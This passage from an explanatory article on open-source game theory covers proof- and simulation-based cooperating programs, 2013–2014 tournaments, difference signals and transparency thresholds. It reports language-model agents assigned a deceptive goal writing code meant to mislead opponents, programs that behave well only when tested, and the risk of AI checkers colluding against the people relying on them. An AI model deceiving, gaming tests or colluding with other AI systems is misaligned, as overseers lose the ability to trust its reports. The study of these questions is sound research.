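| **Proving FairBot** | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, D | C, C if θ ≤ 1 − ε | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| **Always cooperates** | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, D | C, C |

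Every entry has a proof if the programs can search without limit. Barasz and colleagues had already proved the one for PrudentBot and the proving FairBot. Resource limits affect the entries in different ways:

- **Defections by the proving programs** hold under any limit. In a sound system a false statement has no proof, so a longer search wouldn't find one.
- **Cooperation by the proving FairBot** requires a limit long enough for the proof. Critch's limited version of Löb's theorem covers two proving FairBots, and the five steps above fit it too, though Oesterheld sets limits aside.
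- **PrudentBot's cooperation with itself or the proving FairBot** is less secure, because a proof that the other program's search fails may exceed the limit. The simulating FairBot doesn't search for proofs, so this difficulty doesn't arise with it.
- **Cooperation by the simulating FairBot** requires enough time to finish the simulation. If the other program searches through proofs in alphabetical order, the wait could be extremely long.

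Of the conditional cooperators in the table, only CliqueBot requires the other program's text to be identical to its own. The others can cooperate even if their authors haven't agreed on a method, but only if each author intended their program to cooperate. A program written to exploit others may imitate the signs of cooperation.

### Testing an opponent on a harmless program

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to design a program that could recognise cooperators without long chains of simulations. The program would check whether its opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent won't try to exploit a program it believes will cooperate. A program that cooperates only with nice opponents would itself be nice, so such programs should cooperate with one another.

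The first version runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and it cooperates if the opponent does so in that test. The simulating FairBot passes after two nested calls. But the opponent can see which program it is facing, so it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

The post describes an opponent, here called the cheat, that does this. It runs whatever program it faces, but without the opponent's code that the program expects as input. A program that always cooperates doesn't need that input and outputs C, so the cheat cooperates with it. The testing program crashes because it has no opponent to test, so the cheat defects. But the cheat cooperated in the test, so the testing program cooperates and gets 0 while the cheat gets 4. A tester could guard against this trick, but it couldn't stop an opponent from telling it apart from a harmless program.

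The simulating FairBot avoids the problem because it runs the opponent with FairBot's own source code as input, the same input the opponent gets in the real game. PrudentBot uses a third program as a test, but it also requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot itself. An opponent that recognised the test could mislead PrudentBot about how it treats defectors, but it couldn't defect while PrudentBot cooperated.

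The second version inspects the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces each simulation of itself in that code with the answer C, then checks whether the edited program could still defect. A FairBot that simulates its opponent can only output C after this edit, so it passes the check.

An opponent could also trick this version by simulating the inspector against a program that always defects, and cooperating only if the inspector cooperated there. The inspector would defect in that simulation, so the opponent would defect too. But if the inspector replaced the simulation with C, the opponent would appear to cooperate. The author therefore restricted the replacement to simulations of how the inspector treats this particular opponent. The rules would also have to stop programs from disguising such simulations, for example by giving the inspector's code a second name.

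Two problems remained:

- **The inspector fails to recognise its own copy.** The copy never simulates its opponent, so there is nothing to replace. The inspector can't work out what the copy will do, and both defect.
- **A nice opponent may fail to recognise the inspector.** The post's example, BudgetBot, simulates its opponent for at most one second and copies the result, but defects if it runs out of time. The edited version contains no slow simulation, so the inspector judges it to be nice and cooperates. In the real game, BudgetBot may run out of time and defect.

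BudgetBot could also run out of time against the simulating FairBot, so inspection isn't the cause of the second problem. Any program that must reach a conclusion about its opponent within a limit may fail to do so. One commenter suggested giving each program a budget of computing steps, part of which it could pass to the programs it simulates. That would make the limits explicit, but a simulation could still use up its share.

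### The 2013 and 2014 tournaments

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, held a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each entry was a function written in Scheme, a version of the programming language Lisp. It received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to output C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each program played every other program once, but not a copy of itself. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

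*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program, which defected 80% of the time, scored 39 points. The next two, with 38 and 36 points, each cooperated half the time. Glass (2026) cites this result in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* as evidence that the attempts to analyse code had failed.

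Luck also affected the ranking. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times and published the average scores. An entry by Quinn came first with 37.08, one by selbram came second with 36.15, and Sy's program fell to third with 34.95. The programs that chose evenly at random came sixth and seventh.

The new leaders did use their opponents' code, but neither used it much to cooperate. Quinn's program cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated, and defected against all the others. It would therefore have passed the harmless-program test in the 2026 post and then exploited the tester. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice might run out of time.

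Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's move after checking that the opponent was simulating it. Selbram expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but in the original tournament it defected against every opponent.

The participants' accounts describe several kinds of failure:

- **Programming errors.** One entrant wrote a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code in the usual way. Another removed most of a program's features shortly before the deadline because they didn't work on the organiser's system. A third noticed that a simple program cooperated with a constant defector and defected against itself, but submitted it unchanged.
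- **Superficial tests.** The last-placed program searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine". It cooperated with selbram's program because that word appeared in the code.
- **Randomness.** A program that simulated a random opponent could see it cooperate and then meet a defection in the real game.
- **Wrong guesses about the field.** Some entrants designed elaborate programs to deceive other elaborate programs, but most of their opponents were simple. One entrant cooperated with unconditional cooperators only to look harmless to programs that used them as a test.

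These failures show that a person who wants to cooperate may write a program that others can't recognise as a cooperator, or that doesn't do what its author intended. They don't refute the theorems, because nobody submitted a working proof-based FairBot and few of the programs were reliable conditional cooperators. The scoring also discouraged cooperation. Only the highest scorer won the half-bitcoin prize, so an entrant could benefit from lowering a rival's score, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player cares only about its own payoff.

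In a 2014 tournament, eleven programs written in Haskell played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against one another. They could simulate their opponents but couldn't read their code. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and this repeated until one program won or the remaining ones tied. The organiser ran the whole competition 1,000 times.

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place, followed by VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout. Their code differed, but their approach was broadly the same. They simulated the opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

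This is better evidence that independently written programs can recognise each other's conditional cooperation. But repetition made the task easier, because the programs could see how an opponent had behaved in earlier rounds and punish a defection in later ones. An ordinary tit-for-tat player can sustain cooperation this way without examining its opponent's program. Simulation mattered most near the end of a match, when few rounds were left for punishment.

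### Programs that language models write and read

Language models have since made it easier to produce such programs and to interpret unfamiliar ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the Python code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategies to check the predictions.

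They also tested versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and versions in which they had replaced every name with a meaningless string. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Model and method | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
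| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models' accuracy fell only slightly when the names were made meaningless, so they could often disregard the superficial differences that make CliqueBot defect. They were less accurate with strategies that used random numbers, as the simulating FairBot does. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

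The task is the same as the harmless-program test, except that the model predicts what Quinn's program does instead of simulating it. The model could correctly predict that Quinn's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and still be wrong to cooperate with Quinn's program. To recognise a cooperator, the model would have to predict how Quinn's program treats the model's own program, which may depend on what the model decides.

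Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers repeated every pairing ten times.

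They gave the agents one of three objectives. Some had only to maximise their own payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception where it helped. A different model, GPT-4o, then classified the features of their programs:

- The **cooperative agents** mostly wrote defences against the opponent's earlier program, and sometimes copied parts of it. They rarely tried to exploit the opponent.
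- The **deceptive agents** tried to exploit the opponent most often. They were also the only ones that regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead.
- The **plain payoff maximisers** mixed defence and exploitation, depending on the opponent.

The deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. They and the plain maximisers exploited the cooperative agents, but caused them only moderate losses. Since the researchers assigned the objectives, the results don't indicate how often a model would choose to deceive without being assigned to.

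The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents continued to respond to each other, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But most of this adjustment happened between stages, when the agents rewrote their programs. Agents in a one-shot game could not do this, so these results are better evidence about learning to cooperate with a known opponent than about recognising a stranger.

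The researchers also used the average payoffs to calculate how a population would change if more successful types became more common, including which types would survive when each started as a third of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In the other game, described below, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture.

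### Strategies in plain language

Glass lets players submit their strategies as documents in ordinary language instead of programs. In each round, one player acts as dictator and either splits an endowment of 60 equally with a recipient or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies in this case.

Each player's utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the amount it receives. Sharing therefore costs the dictator about 0.68 and gives the recipient about 3.43. If two players each take a turn as dictator, their combined payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

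| | Own payoff over the two rounds |
|---|---|
| **Takes while the other shares** | 7.55 |
| **Both share** | 6.87 |
| **Both take** | 4.11 |
| **Shares while the other takes** | 3.43 |

Seven of the nine strategies depended on the other player's document. The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, is a plain-language FairBot: it shares if and only if the other player would share with it. It shared with every other strategy except the one that always takes. The strategy that always shares and the one that always takes came last.

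The seven conditional strategies form 21 pairs, and both players shared in 15 of them. The six failures seem to reflect disagreement about whom to punish more than difficulty reading the documents. For example, one strategy takes from players it considers too generous to exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. These two take from each other because the first would take from an unconditional cooperator.

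Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 combinations of dictator and recipient, and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them respectively. This suggests that the documents were fairly clear, but it doesn't show that the judgments were accurate. A document does nothing until a model interprets it, so there was no separate behaviour to check the judgments against. In a meeting between real agents, the other agent would make its own decision, and a reader could misjudge what it was going to do. Such a mistake could lose a player one opponent's share, which at these payoffs is worth about five times what the player saves by refusing to share once.

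When two Mirrors meet, it is consistent for both to share and equally consistent for both to take. The judging model decides between these outcomes, whereas the simulating and proving FairBots have to do so themselves. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge, not to the strategies, so two Mirrors with separate and less favourable judges might both take.

### When cooperation means something different to each player

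The players in these trials had the same payoffs, and the organisers usually fixed which act counted as cooperation. Oesterheld's compatibility theorem also assumes the standard payoffs. The programs in his proofs don't refer to payoffs, so they would make the same moves in the uneven game. But the staple maximiser might no longer want to submit such a program, because it gains by defecting against a simulating FairBot whose ε is above one-third. Whoever writes the FairBot therefore needs to know something about the other player's payoffs as well as how that player's program works.

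Copying the other player's move also fails when the two players cooperate by doing different things. The two doctors who disagree about an epidemic are an example. Doctor 1, who believes in malaria, cooperates by ordering bird-flu medicine, and doctor 2 cooperates by ordering malaria medicine. Suppose doctor 1 submits a simulating FairBot that carelessly copies the order itself, while doctor 2 submits a correctly written proving FairBot:

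1. Doctor 2's program orders malaria medicine only if it finds a proof that doctor 1's program orders bird-flu medicine.
2. If it found one, it would order malaria medicine. Doctor 1's program would usually copy that order, and the proof would be wrong.
3. In a sound system there is therefore no such proof, and doctor 2's program orders bird-flu medicine.
4. Doctor 1's program copies this, or orders bird-flu medicine outright, so it orders bird-flu medicine in every case.

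The village gets 750 units of bird-flu medicine and no malaria medicine. Only Doctor 1 cooperated, even though both doctors wrote programs meant to cooperate with anyone who cooperated in return. Doctor 1 could have avoided this by translating the simulated order into its counterpart before acting on it.

The Coin Game, the second game in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, has this feature. A red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. The red player therefore cooperates by taking only red coins and the blue player by taking only blue ones, so they have no cooperative act in common. The game still has a relabelling symmetry, because swapping both the players and the colours leaves it unchanged.

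Kimi K2's programs became more complicated over most stages of this game, but simpler in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers attribute the difference to the planning needed to move on a grid. Each agent also knew its own colour from the rules, so the agents didn't have to discover what cooperation meant for the other player.

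## How much information about the other program is enough

Programs that compare texts, run simulations or search for proofs need complete access to the other program. Players often know much less. They may know who made the other program, have seen part of its code, or have a third party's report about it. Whether this is enough for cooperation depends more on what the information covers than on how much of it there is.

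### A program that receives a single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which each player again chooses a program to submit. Each program receives only a *difference signal*, a possibly noisy number that measures how different the two programs are, and never the other program's code.

The game takes the measure of difference as given, so it could use one that compares the steps of two computations, if someone found a good one. The signal might come from a mediator who inspects both programs and wants them to cooperate, or the programs might be able to observe for themselves that they come from the same code base. Such signals are worth studying partly because machine learning works poorly with full access to the other program. A neural network that reads another network of its own size needs an input at least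 as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

The main example uses the standard payoffs. Each player chooses only a threshold, and its program cooperates if the signal is no higher than that threshold. The signal is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the distance is 0.25. The first program then cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

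If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the signal never exceeds 1. Both programs always cooperate, and each player gets 3. Now suppose one player lowers its threshold by d, where d is at most one-half:

1. The distance between the thresholds rises from 0 to d.
2. The other program cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − d.
3. The player's own program cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d.
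4. The player gains 1 when it defects and 3 when the other program cooperates, so its expected payoff is 2d + 3(1 − d) = 3 − d.

Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the player's payoff by d. If d is more than one-half, the player's program always defects and the payoff is 4 − 3d, which falls to 1 when d is 1. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the other program then cooperates less while the player's own program still cooperates every time. So two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium.

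In this example, a player that reduces its own cooperation rate by 2d reduces the other program's by d. The ratio is one-half, which is more than the one-third that the standard payoffs require but less than the two-thirds that the staple maximiser needs in the uneven game. If the staple maximiser lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.5 in that game, its program always defects, while the paperclip maximiser's still cooperates half the time. The staple maximiser then gets 3.5 instead of 3. The paperclip maximiser's best response is to lower its own threshold to 0.5, and the staple maximiser's best response to that is 0.25. The thresholds keep falling in this way, and the only stable outcome is mutual defection.

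Even with the standard payoffs, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, just as thresholds of 1 are. Two players could settle on 0.3 and cooperate only 30% of the time, or they could settle on never cooperating. But in every equilibrium of this example, they cooperate equally often.

More noise doesn't necessarily make cooperation harder. If the noise ranged from 0 to 10, thresholds of 10 would work exactly as thresholds of 1 do here. Noise with no upper limit, such as noise that follows a bell curve, rules out full cooperation because the signal will sometimes exceed any threshold. Such noise reduces cooperation more when the programs have less to gain from cooperating. If the payoff were 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting alone, no equilibrium threshold could lie above the peak of the bell curve, so the programs would cooperate at most half the time.

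### What one bit can support

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. An outcome of a two-player game can be sustained in equilibrium by some difference signal if and only if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem sets the same condition for programs that read each other's text, so a suitable signal can sustain any outcome that full access can.

The signal needs only one bit. The players agree on a pair of programs, and the signal is 0 if both submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. When a program receives 0, it plays its part in the agreement. When it receives 1, it holds the other player to its minimax payoff. This is CliqueBot, except that whoever produces the signal compares the programs. It also works in the uneven game, because if the staple maximiser submits a different program, the paperclip maximiser's program is certain to defect.

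The same construction can sustain lopsided agreements. With the standard payoffs, the paperclip maximiser might always cooperate while the staple maximiser defects a third of the time, which gives them 2 and about 3.33 respectively. The signal then has little to do with difference in the ordinary sense, since it is 0 for two programs that behave differently and 1 for two copies of the paperclip maximiser's program. Someone has to build the signal for one particular agreement, which the players must already have chosen.

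### Signals that lead to equal payoffs

A second theorem shows what follows when the signal behaves more like a true measure of difference. It places three conditions on the signal:

- No program looks more similar to a given program than that program's own copy does.
- The signal treats both players alike, so exchanging the programs, or exchanging the two readings, leaves the probabilities unchanged.
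- Whatever a player wants to do, it can find a program that does almost exactly that and also looks as different as possible to the other program.

The theorem also applies only to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two players' moves, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they cooperate equally often. The proof has several cases, but the main idea is that a player who gets less than the other could often do better by submitting a copy of the other's program, since no program looks more similar to the original.

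Oesterheld and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when a condition fails. In one, a player's payoff isn't a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, and two players who cooperate also have to settle which of them gives way. The signal can ensure that both cooperate without determining who gets 3 and who gets 1.

In another example, two identical programs play each other, but 10% of the time one of them receives a false report that the other is different. It defects on those occasions, while the other continues to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, the misinformed program's owner gets 3.1 and the other player gets 2.7, so the player with worse information does better. Even so, neither player gains by submitting a different program.

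A program can also use similarity as a threat. In a third example, one player's program takes a very harmful action against any program that might act as it does. The other player's best response is to choose something else, which gives the first player its favourite outcome. The threat works because the signal doesn't let the other player do as it likes and still look different, which violates the third condition.

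The uneven game isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't show how its players would divide the gains. The game between the two doctors who disagree about an epidemic is symmetric if we match bird-flu medicine for one doctor with malaria medicine for the other. The signal would have to use the same matching. If it compared which medicines the doctors ordered, two cooperating doctors would look completely different, and a cooperator would look identical to a defector.

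### Learning to use the signal

Players benefit little from a cooperative equilibrium they can't find, so Oesterheld and colleagues studied this problem by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. A move in this game is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close each network's output is to these two. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −6.

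Each network also received a noisy signal of how much the two networks' outputs differed on average. The networks took turns training, each adjusting to do better against the current version of the other.

None of the 26 pairs trained this way from a random start reached cooperation, and the average utility was about −5.26. A network benefits from a rule like "cooperate with similar opponents" only if its opponent already follows such a rule. Otherwise defecting is better, so neither network gains by adopting the rule first.

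The researchers then added pretraining, in which each network learned separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, the pretrained networks cooperated when the signal was low and moved towards defection as it rose. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average utility over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to the utility of mutual cooperation than to that of mutual defection. The two players' utilities differed by only about 0.04 on average, consistent with the theorem on equal payoffs.

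The pairs had cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but they soon unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues suspected that pretraining can leave networks too willing to cooperate with dissimilar opponents. Learning to tell a copy from a random network doesn't prepare a network for an opponent that has learned to exploit it. The payoffs also favoured cooperation, since a player who cooperated lost 1 and gave the other 5, compared with 1 and 3 in the standard game. The result shows that networks in 2023 could learn this kind of cooperation with help at the start, but it doesn't show what later systems can learn.

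### Changes that the other program can't detect

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial access more generally. Their programs receive a *belief* about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each program on a fixed list. The belief can depend on which program the other player submitted. If it always identifies that program with certainty, the players are in an ordinary program game. If it is the same whatever the other player submits, the players gain nothing by submitting programs instead of choosing their moves directly.

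A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its move without changing what the other program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any move, there must be a second program that makes that move when it receives that belief and gives the opponent the same belief as the first program would.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game. (The theorem covers players who each submit one definite program, not players who choose a program at random.) In the prisoner's dilemma, the argument against mutual cooperation is short:

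1. Suppose the paperclip and staple maximisers' programs both cooperate.
2. The paperclip maximiser switches to a program that defects but looks the same to the staple maximiser's program.
3. The staple maximiser's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The paperclip maximiser gets 4 instead of 3, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

Cooperation fails in this game even if only one player can deviate undetected. If that player is the paperclip maximiser, its program must defect in any equilibrium of this kind. The staple maximiser would then get 0 if its program cooperated, but at least 1 if it submitted a program that always defects. Both therefore defect, however much the paperclip maximiser's program knows about the staple maximiser's.

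This is why one bit can be enough in the folk theorem, where the bit changes whenever either player departs from the agreement. A long report might correctly describe the other program's maker, programming language and purpose, but it wouldn't support cooperation if it read the same for a version that defects. Even good information doesn't guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of access, because a program that always defects does so whatever information it receives.

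### Transparency in a population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used eight prisoner's dilemma programs to measure how cooperation changes with the amount of information. Two always make the same move, and four simulate how the opponent treats other programs. The other two, DUPOC and CUPOD, search for proofs about the opponent.

With partial information, each program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if those opponents have a total probability of at least α, which the researchers call the program's caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, a program has to be at least 80% sure that it is facing one of them. DUPOC loses its guarantee against exploitation under this rule, because the actual opponent may not be one it would cooperate with.

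The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They used two kinds of information. The first tends to make programs that behave alike hard to tell apart, and the second tends to do the same for programs whose code has a similar structure. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

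| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs needed more information, and the most cautious needed information that identified the other program exactly. The change at each threshold was abrupt. For example, with information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation was possible at 0.48.

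In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

The two columns show that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. At a caution of 0.6 and a transparency of 0.25, only information about code supports full cooperation. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.5, only information about behaviour does. Both kinds remove the same share of the uncertainty, but they distinguish different pairs of programs.

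Some of the exact thresholds depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the table assumes one answer to it. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at each level of caution. The thresholds also depend on which programs players can switch to. None of the eight was written to resemble DUPOC and exploit it. If players could write such a program, stable cooperation might require more transparency.

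Duclaux and colleagues have a reason to want the thresholds to be high. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work, and if those systems cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them. A designer of such systems would therefore try to limit what they can learn about each other.

### When selfish learning turns towards cooperation

Access to another program also changes what a player learns by adjusting its own program a little at a time. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) reduces each program to one number. A program's probability of cooperating rises with x, the sum of its own number and γ times the other program's number. The paper calls γ the coupling, and it measures how strongly each program responds to the other. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is one-half when both numbers are 0.

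Each player repeatedly changes its number in whichever direction increases its own payoff. If the numbers start near 0 and a player raises its number slightly, so that its program cooperates more often by δ, the other program cooperates more often by γδ. With the standard payoffs, the player loses δ from its own program's extra cooperation and gains 3γδ from the other's. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above one-third and towards defection if it is below.

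For a general symmetric game with payoffs T (lone defector), R (mutual cooperation), P (mutual defection) and S (lone cooperator), the threshold is as follows, provided that the denominator is positive:

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

The same calculation gives the staple maximiser in the uneven game a threshold of two-thirds. At a coupling of 0.5, the paperclip maximiser would at first learn to cooperate more, and the staple maximiser would learn to cooperate less. An evidential reasoner applies the same thresholds to the correlation between its choice and the other player's, but here the link is causal because each player's number is an input to the other's program.

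Todorov and colleagues tested the formula on four symmetric games, including two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, using 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5 and 20 random starts for each value. In three of the games, the learned behaviour switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating near the predicted value of γ. In the fourth, a player's best response to a cooperator is already to cooperate. The predicted threshold is 0, so any positive coupling turns learning near the starting point towards cooperation.

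Full cooperation can be unstable even above the threshold. Suppose γ is 0.7, each number has to lie between −5 and 5, and both players have reached 5, where their programs cooperate almost every time. If one player then drops to −5, its own program cooperates 18% of the time, while the other player's program still cooperates 82% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the deviating player gets about 3.27 instead of 3. A player that changes its number in small steps might never reach −5, but one that considered every option would find this deviation. In the version of the dilemma that the researchers used, where a lone defector gets 5, full cooperation was stable at a coupling of 1.5 but not at 0.7.

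The coupling is also part of the set-up, so a player can't choose a program that ignores the other's number. When the researchers let a neural network learn the coupling too, it reached high payoffs if the coupling started at 1.5, but it didn't reliably learn to respond to the other program if the coupling started at 0. The networks that learned from a difference signal had the same problem without pretraining. Both experiments suggest that access to the other program can be enough for a cooperative equilibrium to exist without being enough for learners to find it.

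### What has to be visible

For a player to have a reason to cooperate, something that the other program receives must change if the player decides to defect. One can put this in numbers. Suppose the other program defects when it receives a warning and otherwise cooperates. Let h be the probability of a warning if the player defects, and f the probability of a false warning if the player cooperates. The other program then cooperates with probability 1 − f if the player cooperates and 1 − h if it defects. As with correlation, the difference has to exceed one-third for the standard payoffs, so the player should cooperate when

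h − f > 1/3.

In the uneven game, a check deters the staple maximiser only if h − f is more than two-thirds. A check that catches 60% of defectors (h = 0.6) and wrongly accuses 10% of cooperators (f = 0.1) would therefore deter the paperclip maximiser but not the staple maximiser. The one-bit signal in the folk theorem has h = 1 and f = 0, so it deters both.

The only information two programs have about each other may be that they come from the same company or are versions of the same AI model. This is useful if nobody can change a program after it leaves its maker. If an owner can add an instruction to defect, the other program can't detect the change, because the origin is still the same. Even two unmodified programs may share a procedure that defects, as two copies of CUPOD do. An agent that makes its own decision might still treat a shared origin as evidence that the other will choose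 as it does, but it would have to estimate how strong that evidence is. An owner choosing which program to submit can't rely on this evidence, because submitting a defector doesn't change the origin that the other program observes.

A high percentage of matching code can be misleading. If two programs of 10,000 lines differ in one line, they are 99.99% identical, but that line may determine the move. A useful comparison needs to cover only the part of the program that determines the move and any settings, goals or instructions that this part reads.

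In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, irrelevant comparisons weaken the signal in this way. The signal measures how much the two programs' responses differ, averaged over all readings from 0 to K. The programs cooperate less as the signal rises, and stop completely when it reaches a. When the programs meet, however, noise spreads the readings over a range of width ε, which is narrower than K. A player can make its program defect more within that range and leave its other responses unchanged. The larger K is compared with ε, the less this change affects the average. With the standard payoffs, the programs are in equilibrium only if aK/ε is at most 2. If ε is 0.1 and a is 0.2, K can't be more than 1.

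A player may be able to test the other program as a black box, running it on chosen inputs without seeing its code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the program can then change what it does on any untested input without detection. Tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Entrants in earlier tournaments exploited this by behaving well towards harmless programs and defecting against others.

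When a program can't make that distinction, even one test can be enough. The simulating FairBot runs the other program once, with FairBot's own code as input, and copies the result. The run shows very little about how the other program works, but it does show whether that program cooperates with FairBot.

### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

All of this assumes that the information is genuine. In Tennenholtz's example of a program game, one computer receives both programs and runs them, so neither player can show one program and use another. Without such an arrangement, a player could show CliqueBot but run a program that always defects. The other program would receive the same text as before, so it could not detect the switch. If both players can do this, they face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again, even though each has a complete copy of some program's code.

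A difference signal may still work if players can forge it only some of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to make the signal read 0 and succeed with some probability, where the other player never learns of a failed attempt. In the earlier example with thresholds of 1 and the standard payoffs, let p be the probability that each program receives the true signal. If a player submits a program that always defects and looks very different from the other, the other program defects with probability p. The player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if p is at least one-third. So cooperation is possible even if two-thirds of forgery attempts succeed.

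The players could have a third party run both programs or calculate the signal from the programs that are actually running. They would then have to trust the third party instead of each other. Another approach is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a record of the program it has loaded. The players then have to trust the hardware's maker. The record also has to cover everything that affects the program's move, because a program can match the displayed text exactly and still read its instructions from a file the other player hasn't seen.

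Even when the displayed program is the one that is loaded, its owner might replace it after the other player has inspected it, so the check has to apply to the version that makes the move. The owner might also run the agreed program and then defect by hand after it outputs "cooperate". A program game rules this out because the program acts for the player. Outside such a game, reading the code shows only what the program will output, so someone also has to make that output binding.

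## Choosing among cooperative outcomes when goals differ

Suppose the paperclip and staple maximisers have read each other's programs, trust what they read, and know that each will cooperate if the other does. In the uneven game, which has no relabelling symmetry, they still have to choose among several agreements. All of these leave both agents better off than mutual defection, and programs can sustain any of them, but the two agents prefer different ones.

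*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the players agree on the outcome they want and lack only a safe way to reach it, which programs such as FairBot provide. In a bargaining problem, the players want different outcomes, and being able to make conditional commitments doesn't remove the disagreement.

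### The efficient outcomes of the uneven game

In the uneven game, the staple maximiser gets 5 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection. The other payoffs are the standard ones. An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

| Agreement | Paperclips | Staples | Efficient? | Better than mutual defection for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
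| Both always defect | 1 | 2 | No | – |
| A shared coin toss decides whether both cooperate or both defect | 2 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Staple maximiser always defects, the other always cooperates | 0 | 5 | **Yes** | No |
| Staple maximiser defects half the time, the other always cooperates | 1.5 | 4 | **Yes** | Yes |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | **Yes** | Yes |
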